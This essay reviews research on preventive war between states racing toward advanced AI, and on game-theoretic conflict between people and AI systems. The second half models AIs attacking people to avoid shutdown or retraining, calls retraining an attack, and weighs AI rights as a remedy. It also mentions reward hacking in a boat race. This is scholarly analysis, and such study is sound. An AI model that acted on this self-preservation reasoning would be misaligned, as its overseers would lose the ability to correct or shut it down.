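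AI might eventually reduce the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to misjudge a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for AI-assisted inspections of data centres. AI Frontiers objects that such tools may arrive only after AI has passed the points at which they were most needed. In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS was still urging the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track advanced AI's inputs and key performance thresholds.

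CNAS also wanted officials to hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's progress. The exercise could show officials how little they would know when they had to decide. It could also alarm Chinese officials if they heard about it, since they might think the United States was planning an attack.

Better monitoring would help a country that had nothing to hide, but it would remove the doubt protecting a country that really was racing. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable by ending the ambiguous period. Whether it would depends on the gap between the two sides. If they turned out to be nearly level, both could relax, but if one was far ahead, the other would know that it had little time left.

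### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* directly examined the preventive motive as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. It followed a working paper with a similar title by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. The study identified the variables that create pressure for preventive attack and applied them to three scenarios, without trying to calculate a probability of war.

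Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes a future in which the rival never attacks but makes extreme demands once it is stronger, which is the kind of peace that Fearon's declining state fears.

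The study found that an attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and most likely if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Even then, leaders would be tempted to attack only if they thought it could work without leading to a general war, which might bring the ruin they were trying to avoid. Because all these conditions would have to hold at once, RAND judged the absolute probability of war to be low.

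RAND also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, whereas MAIM is mainly about the threat from the country that is behind. A likely reason is that a country with AGI would know what AGI could do and might have new weapons, while a country without it would be relying on a forecast about a stronger opponent. If leaders in the weaker country expected an attack, they would have a motive to pre-empt it but probably not the means to succeed.

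Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems crazy. Rendall and colleagues find a similar problem. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control of it.

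This is one of three reasons Rendall and colleagues give for doubting that states would attack. Another is that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme. The third is that the two leading countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over what looks like a harmless commercial activity.

They still think a war is possible. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles that had not yet been used, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival's decisive lead. This would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. An AI race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there would involve the AI balance even if neither side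 planned it. Both governments might enter such a crisis expecting to win, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and because one of them might not know that the other had already broken into its networks.

People playing governments in games have sometimes been quicker to attack. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers of a game about the AI race reported that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying a transformative system. The developers thought this concern had been growing. Katzke and Futerman cite their results as evidence that a race could lead to war. This evidence is fairly weak because the game tells players that AI will transform the world. That is the same belief RAND identified as dangerous, and real leaders may not hold it.

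### Whether rivals could agree not to race

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and that China knows this. If China does know this, it has a reason to attack the American project.

They see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but the construction, energy use and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the United States gains no lasting lead by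 racing, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the paper's table gives 2 to the country that holds back and 0 to the one that races. That would make holding back the best choice whatever the other country did, so the two numbers must have been swapped. With the numbers corrected, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has a less than 89 per cent chance of racing. They argue on these grounds that monitoring could be far from perfect and still keep both sides to an agreement.

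That is too optimistic. They assume that states regard being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet their numbers make it only slightly worse than a race that both sides join. If being at an enemy's mercy is worth −20 instead of 0, the limit falls from 89 to 28 per cent.

Another of their examples sets a stricter condition for an agreement. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers either outcome a disaster, so it builds. An agreement would change its decision only if monitoring brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. But the example leaves out the risk of war, which is central to the paper. If racing also brought a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the United States would face a 23.5 per cent chance of disaster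 if it raced and 20 per cent if it held back, so racing would be the worse choice.

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also uses simple games to study the race. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the players consider dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse of AI and systems with the wrong goals.

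Even if both sides want an agreement, monitoring it may expose things they need to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it helps an attacker. Schelling had the same worry about inspecting bomber forces.

The problem is worst for widespread technologies that have both civilian and military uses. This describes AI in general, but Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would stand out. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and its owner could keep it separate from the computers that run military systems. They accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

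They are convincing about the buildings but less convincing about what happens inside them. Companies use the same kind of data centre to develop commercial models and to look for the next advance. An inspector who found 100,000 chips would still have to learn what they were computing, and the company would consider much of that a trade secret.

### Protecting the data centres

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI projects harder to attack, so that neither side can gain much by trying. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible,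 rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's version adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. The two countries trust each other too little for the promise to be enough by itself, but it could be a basis for further steps. Mazarr also wants better intelligence about Chinese AI, continued investment so that the United States does not fall far behind, and society-wide protection against dangers from AI.

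Protection should weaken both motives for attack, because a government that expects its AI projects to survive an attack has less reason to pre-empt, and its rival has less to gain from a preventive attack. RAND's study of preventive attack recommends spreading data centres out, strengthening them and building spares. But protection takes years, and a rival that fears a decisive lead would have a reason to attack before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily protected and secretive race would invite panic.

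The disagreement is mainly about how suddenly AI could produce a decisive lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If so, a protected data centre is not much of a threat, and protecting it is as sensible as protecting a bomber. But if recursive self-improvement could give one country an overwhelming advantage within months, a rival might find a protected data centre more frightening than anything else it could see.

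Mazarr's plan also includes hiding parts of the AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries did this, each would hide what the other most wanted to know. Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests that concealment makes mistaken attacks more likely, at least while the attacker still thinks it can succeed. Thick walls, spare power supplies and backup copies in several places do not have this drawback, because a country can adopt them openly and still tell its rival where its data centres are.

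## Mutual fear between people and AI systems

So far the frightened parties have been governments, and AI has been a weapon or a prize. But an AI system with its own goals might also be a party. If people fear what it may do, they have a reason to shut it down. If it expects this, it has a reason to act against them first, because it cannot pursue its goals once it is off. People can foresee this, which gives them a further reason to hurry and puts both sides in the position of Schelling's householder and burglar.

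In this argument, an AI has a goal if its actions tend to bring about a particular result, and it fears an attack if it expects one and acts on that expectation. It does not have to be conscious or feel afraid. An AI that strikes because it thinks people are about to shut it down is acting pre-emptively, while people who shut down an AI because it may later become too strong to control are acting preventively.

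Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that developers create this conflict by telling AI systems, in effect, to adopt human values or be destroyed. Such a threat works only if the AI values its own survival and the developers can permanently keep an advantage over it in knowledge and force, which Sekatskaya doubts. The paper starts from the claim that a person would mistrust whoever made such a threat. That is weak evidence about an AI, whose reactions depend on its training. The point about incentives is stronger, since an AI is unlikely to achieve a goal if its developers delete it or train the goal away.

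### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) model the argument as a game. They consider moderately powerful AI, which might win or lose a conflict with people.

Under present law, such an AI would belong to the company that built it. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to replace or retrain the AI even if it doesn't fear it. The AI can expect the police and the government to side with the company, which gives it a reason to disable people in general, not just its owner. The company benefits from replacing or retraining the AI, but everyone shares the risk of the AI's response.

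In the game, each side can attack or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People hold back | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

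This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack even without fear, and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. The result depends on the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting destroys some of it, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that two attacks destroy more than one.

On a scale where peace is worth 1 and a war in which both sides attack is worth 0, a successful attack is worth 2. Schelling's argument for waiting holds only if a successful attack is worth less than peace. If the table gave a successful attack a payoff of 2,500 instead of 5,000, the game would be a stag hunt, and each side should then hold back as long as it thought the chance of the other attacking was below one-third.

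Salib and Goldstein accept that a stag hunt is a possible model. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many situations without law and is the hardest to escape. Starting from the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it is not evidence that people and AIs would want to attack each other by default.

### How trade could make peace worth more

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose. A promise not to attack would not help either, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it in court.

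Salib and Goldstein also considered giving AIs a right not to be shut down while letting people keep making them work. Suppose that under this arrangement an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI obeys because 1,500 is better than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this works only if the two have more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. The AI would also doubt the promise, because people would give something up by keeping it and could withdraw it later.

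Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from it. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from taking the proceeds. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would from a successful attack.

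The result is a stag hunt, so each side should still attack if it expects the other to. The rights therefore turn a game in which fear does not matter into the one Schelling studied. The next table shows how much fear there could be before peace broke down, if each side chose once, at the start, either to attack or to trade from then on.

| Trades each side expects | Value of peace to each | Trading is better if the danger of attack is below |
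|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 96% |

Trade must therefore be worth a good deal more than victory. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be, because its benefits keep accumulating. They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is too optimistic. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that the relationship will end for some other reason, even a potentially endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. The chance must be below 0.06 per cent for trades of this size to be worth more than the attack. The model also treats the value of victory as fixed, although a victorious AI could keep using what it had seized.

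Peace also depends on people having something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AIs become better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do a tax return in half an hour, but would still save money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers and was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. If it was instead short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

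### Which causes of war would be stronger

A war between people and AIs would destroy things that both could use, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting, as with states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein asks what might prevent such a deal.

Hidden strength would probably be a bigger problem between people and AIs than it is between states. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The two sides could still reach a deal despite this uncertainty if they made the same estimate of their chances. Goldstein expects them to disagree, since they may analyse evidence differently and people may assume that AIs will always be docile. People who assumed this might refuse to bargain, but they would also be less afraid of a first strike.

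Power could also shift faster between people and AIs than it does between states. AI abilities can improve in sudden jumps, and AIs may help to build better AIs. People who expected to lose their advantage would have a motive to attack preventively, and Goldstein notes that the rising side may anticipate this and strike first.

Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities, which need not mean stopping it. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.72 of the total to them. If the AI's chance of winning later rose from 10 to 35 per cent, it would fight unless it got at least 0.28, which would still leave people up to 0.72. They would have a reason to attack now only if they expected its chance to rise above 35 per cent.

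Promises about an off-switch or an AI's freedom to improve itself would be especially hard to keep. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people can then use their advantage to demand more. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whichever side gets the high ground is stronger in the next dispute.

A war between people and AIs would also be harder to limit than a war between states. Schelling observed that states at war often keep to obvious limits, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas, because each side has similar things to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there would at least be a border to respect.

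Goldstein does not identify any major cause of war that would clearly be weaker between people and AI systems. Competition for land might be weaker, since AIs may not value land much, but the paper mentions this only as a reason why the fighting would be hard to predict.

### Whether an AI is really a rival power

A government cannot retrain a foreign rival to share its goals, but developers shape an AI's goals from the start. If they could do this reliably, people and AIs might have nothing to fight over. Salib and Goldstein reply that training rewards behaviour and does not install a chosen goal. In one well-known case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein also count later retraining as an attack, because it would stop the AI from achieving the goals it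 already has.

That second reply assumes that the AI cares about keeping its present goals, which may also depend on training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what people write about AI can be self-fulfilling, making models trained on it more or less aligned. If so, an AI's readiness to treat people as enemies may depend partly on the text its developers trained it on, which they could change before the AI had any goals to defend.

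Another objection is that neither "people" nor "AIs" would act as a single player. Salib and Goldstein answer that standard models of war simplify states in the same way, and that the first AI of this kind might really be one actor, even if it ran as millions of copies, as long as the copies shared a goal and could coordinate. The second reply does not apply to people. Their explanation of why a company would shut down its AI depends on the company ignoring the danger to everyone else, which a single player representing all people would not do.

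Goldstein replies that the theory applies to one AI, many copies or a loose alliance, and that a war could resemble a civil war in which neither side is united. But Goldstein also proposes, as one remedy, building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to act together. If that would help, how many players there are and how well they cooperate must matter a great deal.

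A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, a forum post introducing Goldstein's paper, objected that a disaster caused by AI might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. The reader added that working out how ants might negotiate with people is a small part of the ants' problem. Goldstein accepts in the paper that bargaining models do not apply to an AI vastly stronger than people, and both works cover only AIs of roughly human power. The theory is therefore useful only if AIs stay in that range for some time, and Goldstein's own argument about sudden jumps in ability gives reason to doubt that they will.

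### Whether rights would make an AI more dangerous

An AI with property rights could use its wealth to become so strong that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to a weak AI, which people could control anyway, or to one that could already win with almost no losses. For an AI between these extremes, their model predicts war if it has no rights, so granting them would at worst delay the war. They accept that a later war might be worse for people, so they would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence.

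This reply depends heavily on the assumption that war is almost certain unless AI systems are granted rights. Suppose people have an even chance of winning a war today, and that granting rights would bring lasting peace 60 per cent of the time and an unbeatable enemy the rest of the time. If war is certain without rights, granting them raises people's chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 60 per cent, people have a 70 per cent chance of surviving without granting them, so granting them is a mistake.

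Some critics have the more practical worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this worry to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. Alexander and Simon answer that switching an AI off need not destroy it. If its operators save its state, they can restart it later, so the law could treat a shutdown like quarantine or pretrial detention.

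Alexander and Simon doubt that the rights Salib and Goldstein propose are enough when an AI's survival is at stake. A government can dissolve a corporation, so an AI with only a corporation's rights could still lose everything. They think stable cooperation may require the stronger rights of a natural person, which a government cannot take away. Salib and Goldstein would object that an AI has little reason to believe a government's promise of such rights.

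A reversible off-switch could still reduce the AI's fear. In the trading game with 2,000 trades, the AI should attack if it thinks people are more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If being switched off and saved was worth 800 to it instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 83 per cent. Like a protected bomber, the saved copy would make being struck first less harmful. But the AI would have to trust people to switch it back on with its goals unchanged, which they would be reluctant to do if they had switched it off because of those goals.
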